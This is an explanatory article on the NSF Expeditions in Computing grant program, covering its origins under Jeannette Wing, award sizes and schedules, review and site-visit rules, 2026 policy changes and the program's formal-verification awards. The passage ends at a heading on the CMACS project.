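# The NSF Expeditions in Computing program: origins, award size, selection and its verification awards

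## What the program is and how it began in 2007 and 2008

Expeditions in Computing is a grant program of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. Each grant supports one project, called an Expedition, in which a team of researchers works for years on a large problem in computer science. NSF made the first four awards in 2008, each worth up to $10 million over five years. NSF's *Expeditions in Computing* (2026) sets the current limit at $15 million over seven years.

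Only universities in the United States that teach computing at undergraduate, master's and doctoral level may lead an Expedition or join one as a full partner. They receive the money from NSF and may pass some of it on to two-year colleges and to nonprofits such as museums and professional societies. Companies, national laboratories and foreign organizations may take part only if they bring their own funds. NSF has barely changed these limits since the program's first year.

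NSF, which Congress created in 1950, runs no laboratories itself. Around 2007 it received about 40,000 proposals a year and funded about 11,000. NSF's computing branch, the Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE), runs the Expeditions program. To open a competition, CISE publishes a solicitation, a numbered call for proposals that sets the budget, eligibility rules, deadlines and review criteria. The principal investigator, or PI, is the researcher who leads a funded project and answers to NSF for it.

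NSF supplied 87 percent of federal funding for basic computer science research at universities, according to *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, the CISE directorate's budget request for fiscal 2008. A CISE decision about grant size could therefore affect how most academic computer scientists planned their work.

### From Wing's arrival to the first deadlines

Jeannette Wing became head of CISE on July 1, 2007. She came from Carnegie Mellon University, where she had led the computer science department since 2004. Her research was in formal methods, the use of mathematical models and logic to specify what a system should do, according to Nextgov's *NSF names new CISE assistant director* (2007).

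On October 2, 2007, NSF sent computing researchers a letter in which Wing listed the directorate's open and planned competitions, including Expeditions and four other new programs (NSF, 2007). The founding solicitation, NSF's *Expeditions in Computing* (2007), numbered NSF 07-592, gave teams until November 5 to send a letter of intent, until December 30 to send a short preliminary proposal and, if invited, until April 1, 2008 to send a full one. A team that first heard of the program from Wing's letter had about five weeks to find its members and agree on a subject before the letter of intent was due. NSF announced the winners in August 2008.

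CISE wanted bigger projects even before Wing arrived. In its fiscal 2008 budget request, which predates her, NSF asked for $50 million for research in computing fundamentals and for "larger, experimental projects" that would make computer systems more reliable and robust. Much of the money was to come from Information Technology Research, an older priority area that CISE was winding down. The budget line doesn't name a program, so its connection to Expeditions is likely but still a guess.

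### The case against incrementalism

Wing's reasons are clearest in her slides for *Computer Science Meets Science and Engineering* (Wing, 2007), a talk she gave at a workshop on high-end computing five weeks into the job. One line about NSF's role read "Say 'No' to incrementalism!", meaning research that extends known results by small, safe steps. She wanted NSF to back "high risk" work with long-term impact, which might lie far in the future, create new economies and change how societies behave. On the same slide, she also told CISE to preserve its core, the standing programs that pay for ordinary grants.

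In *State of NSF and CISE*, Wing (2008) showed almost the same slide to the directorate's advisory committee the following May. Neither version mentions Expeditions. The program fits the slide's general principles about funding well, but Wing did not write them to defend $10 million grants.

Others shared her complaint. In September 2007 the Computing Research Association, which represents academic and industrial computing research, described a new report by the president's science advisers, who had found federal computing research "imbalanced in favor of low-risk projects", with too many small and short-term efforts.

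Wing thought researchers shared the blame with the agencies for incremental research. Her May 2008 slides listed "Breaking Cycle of Incrementalism" as a topic for committee discussion, along with the question of what kinds of funding could change behavior. The possible next steps ranged from a meeting of all department heads to "Do nothing". CISE was still looking for remedies besides large grants in November, three months after the first Expeditions awards, when it and two partner bodies brought 44 leaders from universities and industry together for a day. The Computing Community Consortium (2008) reported that one of the meeting's four topics was whether a different reward structure would encourage long-range thinking.

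### An open call with three goals

In the solicitation, NSF described the program as "underconstrained by design". It let teams choose their own topics, whereas most of CISE's ordinary programs covered a particular field. Cyber Trust, for example, funded research on secure and dependable systems. A team that won an Expeditions award for a project on software verification had picked that subject itself, so the list of winners does not necessarily show NSF's priorities.

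NSF did set three goals for the program as a whole:

- to start far-reaching research on deep scientific questions or hard problems in computing, or on applications with large benefits for society;
- to inspire Americans, especially from under-represented groups, to take up careers in computing;
- to produce research and education results that would reach users outside the project and benefit science, the economy or society.

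Each project also had to encourage "informed risk-taking" and achieve more than its parts could separately. A team could come from one department or many institutions, and could include people from outside computing if the problem required them.

The call has since become less open. In the 2026 solicitation, NSF no longer describes the program as underconstrained. It suggests research areas, including new computer architectures for intelligence and mathematical theories of how systems learn, but does not limit teams to them. NSF also removed the mention of under-represented groups from the second goal, which is now to inspire Americans to pursue ambitious foundational research.

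### Between the ordinary grant and the research center

Expeditions filled a gap in the range of grants that a computer scientist could seek from NSF. The agency described that range at the end of the 2007 solicitation:

| Type of grant | Budget |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CISE grant, one investigator | from about $50,000 a year |
| Ordinary CISE grant, several investigators | up to $1 million a year |
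| Expedition | up to $2 million a year for five years |
| Engineering Research Center or Science and Technology Center | $3 million to $4 million a year for ten or eleven years |

An Expedition paid twice as much per year as the largest ordinary team grant. Centers cost far more, $30 million to $44 million each over their lifetimes, and had different purposes. Engineering Research Centers were meant to tie discovery to new technology and to train engineers, and Science and Technology Centers worked through partnerships among universities, national laboratories and industry. A group that had one ambitious idea and needed, say, $1.5 million a year was suited to neither the ordinary programs nor the centers.

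Risky work was especially hard to fund. NSF already had a grant for exploratory, high-risk research, the Small Grant for Exploratory Research, but capped it at $200,000 over two years, and most awards were smaller. That was enough to test an idea, but not to keep a dozen investigators and their students working on a problem for five years.

In June 2008 Wing (2008) described Expeditions as a complement to the small, medium and large projects that CISE funded through its other competitions. A decade later James Kurose, who then headed CISE, said in MeriTalk's *NSF Celebrates 10 Years of Expeditions Projects* that the scale of the awards allows deeper and longer collaborations on fundamental questions.

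### A tight budget and few recorded doubts

CISE started the program in a year when its budget grew less than NSF had requested. For fiscal 2008, which began in October 2007, NSF had requested $574 million for the directorate, a rise of 9 percent, but CISE received about $535 million, a rise of 1.5 percent. Wing listed the difference as "missed opportunities of $39 million", and the Computing Research Association's *FY 09 Budget Close-Up* (2008) described the appropriation as "austere".

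The share of proposals that CISE funded was already falling, from 32 percent in 2000 to a projected 21 percent or less for 2007. The plan to run fifteen Expeditions at once would cost up to $30 million a year, between 5 and 6 percent of CISE's 2008 budget. The same money could have paid for a year of 30 team grants at the $1 million maximum, or 600 grants at the $50,000 minimum.

The documents from autumn 2007 contain no objections. In *Thinking About Computing*, her November column for the field's newsletter, Wing (2007) mentioned Expeditions once, in a list of initiatives, and referred readers to her October letter. Most of the column was about five "Deep Questions" for computer science. The first was whether P equals NP, or whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Another was what is computable, including by DNA and quantum computers.

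The advisory committee met on October 19, 2007, seventeen days before the first letters of intent were due. NSF's *Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2007) contain one reference to Expeditions, as one of the ways CISE was stimulating "transformative research". They record no discussion of the program's design and no concern that it would take money from small grants. In the most closely related exchange, members asked whether NSF should judge its investments by the success rate of proposals or by the share of qualified investigators with funding. Arden Bement, the director of NSF, answered that exciting ideas would always grow faster than the agency's budget.

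Members raised a sharper doubt about GENI, a separate and larger plan for a national test network for internet research. Some were concerned that other computer scientists saw it as a way for networking insiders to get resources. The minutes are a summary, so they may omit a similar concern about Expeditions. But NSF had already published the Expeditions solicitation, so an objection would have come late.

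### The four projects of 2008

CISE planned to make three awards in the first year, and on May 2, 2008, Wing still told the advisory committee to expect three. CISE made four, and in Route Fifty's *NSF makes first grants in ambitious computer research program*, Timothy Pinkston, the NSF officer in charge of the program, attributed the extra award to the projects' "exceptional promise".

That explains why NSF liked the fourth project, but not where the extra money, up to $10 million, came from in a year when CISE had received less than it asked for. The payment schedule may have helped. An Expedition's budget is spread over five years, so most of the cost would fall in later budgets. *Computer and Information Science and Engineering*, NSF's request for fiscal 2009, shows that CISE had asked for almost $639 million for that year, 19.5 percent more than it had.

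Princeton University led a project on intractability with Rutgers, New York University and the Institute for Advanced Study. A problem is intractable when no computer can solve large versions of it in a reasonable time. Even planning the best route through a list of places seems to be intractable. The team set up a Center for Intractability to study these limits and their uses. For example, the codes that protect online payments depend on problems that are hard to solve.

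Cornell University's project was based on the idea of computational sustainability. The team applied optimization, machine learning and the mathematics of changing systems to questions about the environment, the economy and society. Its partners were Bowdoin College, Howard University, Oregon State University, the Conservation Fund and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which could not use NSF money under the program's rules.

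Researchers at Stanford University, the only institution to win alone, set out to build an open platform for the mobile internet. It was meant to let users reach their data and services securely from any network, with access based on their identity. This is the 2008 award that NSF now cites as a success. The agency credits it with helping to advance software-defined networking, in which software controls a network centrally instead of each switch following its own settings. This approach is now standard in data centers. NSF makes the claim in a document meant to attract applicants.

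The fourth team, from the California Institute of Technology and the University of Washington, worked on molecular programming. Living cells use DNA and RNA to carry instructions. The researchers wanted to write their own instructions into such molecules, outside any living thing, and to develop the computer science needed to do it systematically.

Two of the four subjects are close to Wing's "Deep Questions." Intractability relates to her question about P and NP, and molecular programming relates to her question about what is computable. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, so the overlap may reflect the interests of computer scientists in general that year more than Wing's own. Her May slides list cybersecurity and cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment, among the topics of the first competition, but none of the four winning projects focused mainly on security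 or verification, her own specialty.

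## How much an Expedition pays, for how long, and how often NSF awards one

NSF planned to add three Expeditions every year, each receiving up to $2 million a year for five years, until fifteen were running at once at a total cost of $30 million a year. The four 2008 projects cost at most $8 million in their first year, or 1.5 percent of CISE's budget.

NSF has since changed nearly every number in that plan.

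### The larger award of 2020

NSF kept the original maximum award for twelve years. It still applied in the 2018 solicitation, which limited each competition to $30 million. In 2020 NSF raised the maximum to $15 million over seven years and the limit per competition to $60 million, enough for four full-size awards.

NSF cited "recent community inputs" and a change in the problems that suited the program, but did not mention inflation. The problems had become more complex and needed more data and computing power. More of them also came from society's needs, so computer scientists had to work with colleagues in other disciplines. Teams would therefore be larger and take longer to get started.

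NSF advised teams to use the first two years for planning and recruitment, and the last two for "stretch goals" and for deciding what should follow the project. A team may ask for up to $3 million in total for Years 1 and 2, up to $3 million a year for Years 3 to 5, and up to $3 million in total for Years 6 and 7. NSF kept these phases and sums in the 2026 solicitation, NSF 26-525.

A new Expedition can start with less money than one from 2008, with an average of $1.5 million a year instead of $2 million. The yearly maximum doubles in Year 3 if the project passes a site visit in Year 2. The final $3 million depends on another site visit in Year 5.

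NSF prohibits universities from pledging their own money in a proposal, so they cannot use it to make a bid more attractive. In the 2026 solicitation, NSF told teams to budget for undergraduate researchers from the start because it will not add money for them after the award.

### What the money buys

The maximum award grew by 50 percent between 2008 and 2026. US consumer prices also rose by roughly half, so a full-size award buys about as much in total as it did in 2008.

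In an average year, an Expedition award now buys nearly 30 percent less than it did in 2008. Spread over seven years, $15 million comes to $2.14 million a year, only 7 percent more than in 2008, but a team would need about $3 million a year to match the original award's buying power. Only Years 3 to 5 reach that level. The choice of price index hardly matters to whether the award has lost buying power, because a 7 percent rise over 18 years would offset inflation of only about 0.4 percent a year.

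The funding gap between an Expedition and a research center has also widened. In 2007 a center received at most twice as much per year as an Expedition. The three Science and Technology Centers that NSF announced in 2026 will each get about $6 million a year for an initial five years, almost three times the Expedition average. The largest ordinary CISE team grants have stayed at about $1 million a year.

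### How one $12 million project gets its money

In 2024 NSF announced $36 million for three projects, an average of $12 million each, which is $3 million less than the maximum. The budget phases probably explain the difference, since the limits for the first five years add up to $12 million.

One of the three is CoDec (computational decarbonization), which is developing computational methods to reduce carbon emissions from power grids, buildings, transportation and computing itself. The University of Massachusetts Amherst leads it, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT, the University of Chicago, UCLA and the University of Wisconsin-Madison as partners. Its funding totals $12 million, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago partners with UMass on NSF Expedition to elevate computational decarbonization*, and lasts five years, according to UMass Amherst.

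NSF may add two more years and $3 million if CoDec passes its Year 5 visit. The team may instead have proposed only five years, which would fit the limit of "up to seven years" in NSF's *New funding opportunity*, a short notice about the current competition. A later extension seems more likely, because NSF asks reviewers whether the plan really needs seven years, and a five-year proposal would do badly on that question.

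NSF is releasing the money in installments. HigherGov, a website that compiles federal grant data, shows that NSF first committed $1.5 million to UMass Amherst for a project starting in June 2024. By November 2025 the total was $6 million, half the announced sum. That equals the maximum for the first three years ($1.5 million in each of the first two and $3 million in the third). If the installments followed the phases, NSF had committed the third year's money more than six months before that year began.

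UMass Amherst receives the grant and planned to pass part of it to other institutions as subawards. It is unclear how the six universities divide the money, but an equal split would give each $400,000 a year, including overhead. Although an Expedition is one of CISE's largest awards, a partner university may receive no more from it than from an ordinary team grant.

### From every year to every other year

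The competition was yearly until 2010. NSF then moved to one every 18 months, with three or four awards each time. In 2014 NSF set the deadlines two years apart and changed the number of awards to two to four each time.

Both times it left the limit for a competition at $30 million, so the amount CISE planned to commit each year fell from $30 million to $20 million and then to $15 million. The limit was too low for four full-size awards, which would have cost $40 million. When NSF doubled the limit in 2020, the yearly amount returned to $30 million, though that was worth less by then.

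NSF's *Expeditions in Computing Awards* lists 30 projects in ten rounds:

| Year | Awards | Planned interval between competitions | Maximum per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4 | 1 year | $10 million over 5 years |
| 2009 | 3 | 1 year | $10 million over 5 years |
| 2010 | 3 | 1 year | $10 million over 5 years |
| 2012 | 4 | 18 months | $10 million over 5 years |
| 2013 | 2 | 18 months | $10 million over 5 years |
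| 2016 | 3 | 2 years | $10 million over 5 years |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 years | $10 million over 5 years |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 years | $10 million over 5 years |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 years | $15 million over 7 years |
| 2024 | 3 | 2 years | $15 million over 7 years |

The 2020 winners came under the old terms because they had applied before NSF raised the maximum.

The number of awards per round has hardly changed, so the decline in awards is mostly due to the longer gaps between rounds. CISE made ten awards in the three years from 2008 to 2010 and eleven in the seven years from 2018 to 2024.

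The gap between 2013 and 2016 is longer than any planned interval. In its 2010 solicitation, NSF scheduled a round with preliminary proposals due in September 2013. It then issued new dates starting in March 2014, and the March round probably replaced the September one.

### How many projects run at once

NSF has also changed the number of Expeditions it says it supports, or aims to support, at one time. That number does not always match the one implied by the award schedule (awards per year multiplied by the length of a project).

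| Solicitation | Planned awards | Maximum length | Number the schedule could sustain | Number NSF gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 3 a year | 5 years | 15 | 15 |
| 2010 | 3 to 4 every 18 months | 5 years | 10 to 13 | 10 or more |
| 2014 and 2018 | 2 to 4 every 2 years | 5 years | 5 to 10 | 12 or more |
| 2020 | 2 to 4 every 2 years | 7 years | 7 to 14 | 10 to 12 |
| 2026 | 2 to 4 every 2 years | 7 years | 7 to 14 | 6 to 8 |

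CISE could not have met the 2014 and 2018 target, because even four awards in every round would have sustained only ten projects. Longer projects made the 2020 figure of 10 to 12 possible.

The drop to between six and eight projects in 2026 is harder to explain, because NSF changed neither the length of the projects nor the planned number of awards. Three awards per round would keep seven or eight projects running at once if each lasted five years, as CoDec is currently due to, while two per round would keep seven running if each lasted the full seven years.

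Six to eight projects at the average rate would cost $13 million to $17 million a year. That is about half of the $30 million a year allowed by the limit of $60 million per competition, so applicants can't count on NSF spending the full amount. The limit is also "subject to the availability of funds".

The award list gives a rough count of active projects. If every project ran for five years, 14 were active at the end of 2012, close to the original goal. The same count for the end of 2026 is five, two from 2022 and three from 2024. Extensions of older projects or awards missing from the list would raise that number.

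### The 2025 round

NSF should have named a new group of winners in 2026. Teams submitted preliminary proposals in June 2024, and those NSF invited had until July 9, 2025 to submit full ones. NSF told them to plan for a June 2026 start. But in August 2026 its award list still ended with the 2024 projects, and no announcement of winners or of a cancellation has been found. NSF may have rejected all the proposals, postponed its decision or failed to update the list.

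NSF was making unusually few grants of any kind at the time. Grant Witness (2026), a project that tracks federal research grants, found that the agency made no awards from June 4 through June 12, 2026, just when the new Expeditions were due to begin. That nine-day halt explains little by itself, but by early July NSF had made only 2,179 grants in the fiscal year, against an average of 5,865 by that point in fiscal 2021 to 2024, according to the Association of American Universities, which represents research universities (AAU (2026)). Neither organization linked these figures to Expeditions, so a connection is only a possibility.

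The next round is late as well. Under the 2020 schedule, preliminary proposals were due on June 22, 2026. NSF stopped accepting proposals until it published a new solicitation on August 17, and it moved the deadline to December 2. Full proposals are due on July 27, 2027, for projects that would start in mid-2028. Unless the 2025 round still produces awards, the gap between the 2024 projects and the next ones will be four years, the longest in the program's history.

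NSF sets the deadline as the first Wednesday in December of every other year. A team that missed the December 2, 2026 deadline can next apply by December 6, 2028, and would receive any award money around the middle of 2030.

### InTrans, the fund for work with industry

From 2014 until 2026, a team near the end of its Expedition could apply for an Innovation Transition award, or InTrans. NSF used these awards to supplement funding from companies that wanted to develop the team's results further. In 2018, NSF added detailed rules to the solicitation and opened InTrans to Frontier projects, which are large CISE grants in cybersecurity and cyber-physical systems.

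Under the 2020 InTrans rules, a team first had to find a company willing to pay for at least three years of research. NSF would then add up to one dollar for every three from industry, for up to two years. In NSF's example, the agency could add $1.4 million to a company's $4.2 million. A team could receive at most $1.5 million from InTrans over the life of its project, which required $4.5 million from industry.

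NSF would match only cash contributions from companies, not staff time or fees for joining a consortium. CoDec, for example, plans to set up an industry consortium, but its membership fees would not have qualified. Teams also had to release, under an open-source license, any software they developed with an InTrans award.

NSF removed InTrans from the program in the 2026 solicitation without giving a reason. It still lists putting results into practice among the program's goals, but a team that wants to continue its work with a company can no longer seek a matching grant through Expeditions.

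## How a team is selected and how it keeps the money

A team that met the December 2, 2026 deadline for preliminary proposals can expect to start work about nineteen months later. NSF will invite some teams to submit full proposals, due July 27, 2027.

The first round took only about nine months from letters of intent to the selection of winners. NSF expected to send invitations by the end of February 2008, which left teams about a month to write a full proposal. The two deadlines are now almost eight months apart, although NSF doesn't say when it will send invitations. The slower schedule is a disadvantage in a fast-moving field, because a team had to describe its research in December 2026 but cannot begin it until 2028.

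### Who may join a team

NSF encourages researchers to come together "within or across departments or institutions", so a team may come from a single university, as Stanford's winning team did in 2008. All three 2024 winners were partnerships of several universities, according to NSF. Harvard leads Carbon Connect, a group of seven universities that aims to reduce the environmental impact of computer systems. CoDec has six universities, and the University of Texas at Austin leads a team of four that is redesigning operating systems around machine learning.

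Each person may join only one proposal per round, whether as PI, co-PI or another senior member. If someone appears on two preliminary proposals, NSF accepts the one that arrived first and returns the other without review, so one person's double commitment can eliminate a whole team. NSF encourages the lead applicant to email a list of likely members a week before the deadline, which may help catch such clashes.

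Universities face no such limit. Carnegie Mellon, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Wisconsin-Madison each belonged to two of the three winning teams in 2024.

NSF's money cannot go to companies, national laboratories or foreign organizations. A US university that wants to spend it at an overseas branch campus must explain why the team cannot do that work on its US campus.

The solicitation limits two-year colleges to a share of a university's grant. This rule follows a more general statement that lists them among the institutions that may submit proposals. NSF makes the same general statement on Grants.gov, the federal website for grant competitions.

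NSF leaves the subject open, so a team may have to choose one before it knows who its members should be. Murray Wiki's *2007 NSF Expeditions Proposal* (2007), the planning notes of a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), lists four ideas from the group's first meeting: more efficient energy use, an internet for spacecraft, autonomous robots, and health systems, which it describes as "probably not as good a match". Caltech won an award in 2008, but for molecular programming, which was not on the list.

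### The preliminary proposal

A preliminary proposal contains a one-page summary, a project description of up to 11 pages, a one-page budget summary for all seven years, and lists of the people and institutions involved. NSF will not review a preliminary proposal that includes anything it did not ask for, such as a data management plan.

Every team has the same 11-page limit, however many research groups it includes. In those pages, the team must describe its research, justify the size of the budget and explain how it will manage the project, including who will coordinate it. It must also address each of the program's three goals and five characteristics that NSF expects of an Expedition, including informed risk-taking and a well-integrated team.

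Until 2026, teams had to use one of those pages for a plan to bring more people from under-represented groups into computing. In a full proposal, the plan could take up two pages. NSF required the plan to include an evaluation and told teams to spend part of their budget on experts in such work. NSF dropped the requirement for a plan in the 2026 solicitation but kept the page limits, so teams now have more room to describe their research. It did not mention the change in the solicitation's revision notes, which cover only the end of InTrans and updated award conditions.

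Immediately after submitting its proposal, the team emails NSF a single PowerPoint slide summarizing its vision, which the review panel uses in its discussions. Panelists who have not read the proposal closely may know the project mostly from this slide.

NSF also collects the names of each senior member's collaborators to help it choose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Only NSF staff can see these names. In a small field, a large team and its past co-authors may include many of the people best qualified to judge the proposal.

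### What reviewers ask

Every NSF proposal has to meet two criteria: intellectual merit (its potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). The National Science Board (2026), NSF's governing body, found both criteria appropriate in February. President Trump dismissed all the board's members in April, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies, but NSF still uses the criteria.

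For Expeditions, NSF also asks reviewers whether the research goals are important, large or complex enough to justify the investment. A proposal to improve one well-understood technique would probably fail this test, however good the science, because an ordinary team grant of $1 million a year could pay for it. Reviewers also consider whether the work needs seven years. A plan that reached its main result in Year 4 and then moved on to loosely related studies would look weak.

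NSF also requires an Expedition to have objectives that a collection of smaller projects could not achieve, even if they were "provided with similar resources". A team therefore can't qualify just by showing that its work costs $15 million. Suppose that five groups each propose to look for bugs in a different kind of software. Five separate grants of $3 million would produce the same results, so the proposal would fail. It would do better if the groups needed each other's work, for example if one proved that a processor behaves as specified and another used that proof to show that the software running on it is safe.

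A team of excellent scientists can still be rejected for weak management. Reviewers ask whether the leaders have the experience and capacity to run a complex project, whether the plan for collaboration is likely to work, and whether a coordinator has clearly defined duties. NSF also expects the team to describe how it will bring its members together regularly.

Reviewers also look for documented commitments from the universities and others. NSF does not explain what would count as a commitment, and it bans universities from pledging their own money.

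The last management question is whether the budget suits the project. The Grants.gov listing could mislead applicants here too, because NSF gives $15 million there as the minimum award, but as the maximum in the solicitation. A team that inflated its budget to reach that sum would risk criticism from reviewers.

Most of these questions date from 2007. By 2020 NSF had added the ones about the seven-year plan and the coordinator. The question about scale used to cover education and broadening participation as well as research goals, but in 2026 NSF limited it to research goals.

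Past winners may apply again if they propose substantially new research. Reviewers then judge what the team achieved with its first award, including its results, its outreach and, where relevant, its work with industry. Cornell has won twice for computational sustainability, in 2008 and again with a project called CompSustNet.

### The odds in the first round

Wing gave CISE's advisory committee these figures for the first competition in May 2008, before NSF had announced the winners:

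| Stage | Proposals | People named | People per proposal | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | 122 | 1,241 | 10 | 130 |
| Preliminary proposal | 75 | 1,000 | 13 | 130 |
| Full proposal | 20 | 360 | 18 | 53 |

Her slide also gives a "27% success rate", which matches the 20 of 75 teams that NSF invited to submit full proposals. NSF funded four of them, or about 5 percent of preliminary proposals and 20 percent of full proposals.

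NSF had decided in advance to invite no more than twenty teams, so the 27 percent depended on how many teams applied. It does not show how many preliminary proposals the reviewers considered good enough.

The average team was larger at each successive stage. Reviewers may have preferred larger teams, but teams could also add members after an invitation. Each person could join only one proposal, so about 1,000 different people joined preliminary proposals that winter, and most of them did not advance past that stage.

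NSF did not give such counts in its later solicitations or when it announced the 2024 awards, and none have turned up elsewhere. The 5 percent figure is at best a rough guide for current applicants. The first round had the most awards NSF has ever made in one competition, while the current one follows a long gap in which more teams may have prepared proposals. The solicitation also no longer sets a limit on invitations.

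### From invitation to award

An invited team expands its project description to 25 pages and must respond to the issues reviewers raised about the preliminary version. NSF asks for up to a page on intellectual property and ethics, including an ethics program for everyone on the project, from professors to undergraduates. The team replaces its budget summary with a detailed budget for each of the seven years, following the phases NSF prescribes, and must justify any equipment item that costs more than $10,000.

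NSF can send the proposal to individual experts, convene a panel or hold a reverse site review, in which the applicants travel to the reviewers or meet them remotely. Every version of the rules since 2007 has allowed for a reverse site review, but NSF does not promise one. Any such review takes place before NSF makes an award, while the team is still competing with others.

A program officer, the NSF staff member who manages the review, weighs the reviewers' advice and recommends whether to fund the project. Under the 2020 rules, that recommendation went to the head of a division, and a grants officer then made the award. In early 2026, NSF told researchers that CISE had replaced its divisions with new sections (NSF, 2026). One of them, "Center Scale and Testbeds", probably includes Expeditions.

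Only the grants officer can commit NSF's money. A university that hires people based on an encouraging call from a program officer does so at its own risk.

### Fewer reviews and more discretion

In December 2025, NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes*, a memo to staff, lowered the minimum for most full proposals from three reviews to two. An NSF employee may write one of the two in the rare cases when the program officer cannot get enough outside reviews. The memo also lets program officers recommend an award without a panel discussion if they think the written reviews support it.

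NSF made these changes because a 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of proposals and the agency had fewer people to handle them. By February 2026, its staff was 65 percent of what it had been a year earlier (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*).

It is unclear how much the changes affect Expeditions. In the memo, NSF allowed case-by-case exceptions for large competitions, including those for research centers. In the August 2026 solicitation, NSF still expects three or more outside experts to review a proposal "in most cases". This is close to the older rules, under which three to ten outside experts usually reviewed each proposal, but it allows for fewer.

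Shorter feedback could matter more to applicants than the number of reviews. NSF told program officers that most panel summaries should be no longer than five sentences. An invited team has to address the concerns about its preliminary proposal. If the panel's summary is that short, the team will have to infer from the individual reviews which objections decided the discussion.

NSF may change the process again before it judges the full proposals in 2027. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced experiments with "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion a proposal that a panel might reject. Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, wanted to find promising ideas that are too divisive for a committee. People have long worried that panels reject such ideas, and the concern would apply well to Expeditions, since NSF asks teams to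 take risks and then has groups of experts compare the teams. He did not say which programs would try Golden Tickets.

In the 2026 solicitation, NSF says it may prefer institutions with lower indirect cost rates, "all else being equal after merit review". This rate is the percentage a university adds to a grant for overhead, such as buildings and administration. NSF cites Executive Order 14332, on federal grantmaking, but does not explain whose rate would count when several universities apply together. It also particularly welcomes proposals from early-career researchers and proposals in areas that match the administration's priorities, though neither is a review criterion.

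### Site visits after the award

Winning the competition secures only the first part of the money. Under the original rules, NSF sent reviewers to each project at the end of Year 2 to decide whether it deserved support in Years 3 to 5. For a project with the maximum budget of $10 million, $6 million depended on that visit.

NSF now plans visits in Years 2 and 5, and may add others in Years 4 and 6. Under the phased budget, four-fifths of a full-size award depends on passing the Year 2 visit. That includes the last fifth of the award, which also depends on the Year 5 visit.

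The usual panel that judges proposals meets behind closed doors, as NSF's *Proposal Review Panels* explains, because its members discuss confidential information. A site visit is partly open, and NSF has published its agenda in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. NSF's *Proposal Review Panel for Computing and Communication Foundations* (2018) gives the schedule for CompSustNet's Year 2 visit, which took place in Boston that September:

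- On the first evening, the visitors met privately for two hours to discuss the project and the review.
- The next day, professors, staff and students gave presentations and answered questions from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m., with a midday break that included a half-hour private discussion among the visitors. The panel and NSF staff then held a three-hour working dinner.
- On the last morning, the project's leaders had two hours to respond to the panel's concerns. The panel spent four hours writing its report, and presented it to them that afternoon.

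The team thus learned of the panel's objections and could answer them before the report was final. Applicants who submit a written proposal usually cannot do this within a round.

A 2012 visit to the University of California, San Diego followed much the same pattern. NSF's *Proposal Review Panel for Computing Communication Foundations* (2012) lists a morning of presentations, seven hours of private drafting and a second morning for the team's response. Each panel's task was to assess progress and advise NSF on further support, but NSF decided whether to continue or stop the funding.

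No Expedition is known to have lost its funding after a visit. The best evidence is an account of a May 2013 meeting of project leaders that Hager (2013), a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote for the Computing Community Consortium's blog. His list of presentations includes all 14 projects that NSF had funded by then. Ten of them dated from 2010 or earlier and should already have had their Year 2 visits, so NSF had probably not ended any of those ten. It could still have cut a project's budget without removing it from the program, and the list doesn't cover later projects.

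The visits also affect the kind of grant NSF can use. In its 2025 memo, NSF told staff to prefer standard grants, which commit the full sum at the start, to continuing grants, which it pays in installments. An Expedition may receive either. A standard grant would remove much of the financial pressure from a site visit. However, the memo allows exceptions for risky or long awards, and an Expedition could qualify as both.

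Between visits, the team has to report to NSF every year and keep a public website. In Years 4 to 7 it must also write an annual account of one result for a general audience. The first teams had to write three a year.

### Ending a project for other reasons

A project that passes its visits could still lose its money. In the 2026 solicitation, NSF warns that awards may include provisions for "termination for convenience", which let the government end a grant even if the recipient has met all its obligations. The 2020 solicitation contained no such warning.

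NSF considered going further by changing its general grant rules. The draft changes would have let it cut or end an award, or replace the PI, for reasons that included "changes in priorities", according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies. The White House budget office (OMB) had proposed similar powers for all federal agencies in May. In November NSF dropped its plan to follow that proposal, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

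The warning to Expeditions applicants still stands after that decision because it rests on the executive order. The government-wide rule could also still take effect. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported that the White House cannot make the rule final before mid-December 2026, but that is well before NSF chooses the next Expeditions. If NSF used such a power freely, a seven-year project that starts in 2028 would need priorities that suit more than one administration, since it would run until 2035, through two presidential elections.

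## Which verification and trustworthy-systems teams won, and what that shows

Three of the 30 projects on NSF's award list are mainly about formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Carnegie Mellon led the first in 2009, the University of Pennsylvania led the second in 2012, and Princeton led the third in 2016. No later Expedition has been mainly about verification.

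### What a proof adds to testing

A tutorial by DeepSpec (2016), the Princeton-led team, uses a toy compiler as an example. The compiler turns an arithmetic expression into instructions for a simple machine that keeps its numbers in a stack. To compute 10 × 4, the machine should push 10 onto the stack, push 4, and multiply the two. But the compiler's multiplication rule has a bug and compiles the first number twice. The machine therefore multiplies 10 by 10, and (10 × 4) + 2 comes out as 102 instead of 42.

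Testing could miss this slip, because any test that only adds and subtracts would pass, and so would 3 × 3. In a later talk, DeepSpec (2019) specified that, for every expression, running the compiled instructions on an empty stack leaves exactly the value of that expression. A proof has to cover multiplication of any two numbers *a* and *b*, so with the slip in place it would have to show that *a* × *a* always equals *a* × *b*. This is false, so the proof can't be finished, and the step where it gets stuck points to the faulty rule.

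Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, stress that a proof holds only for a particular specification and under particular assumptions. For instance, the toy specification doesn't cover how fast the compiled program runs, and the proof assumes that the real machine works like the one in the definition.

### CMACS: model checking for aircraft and cancer

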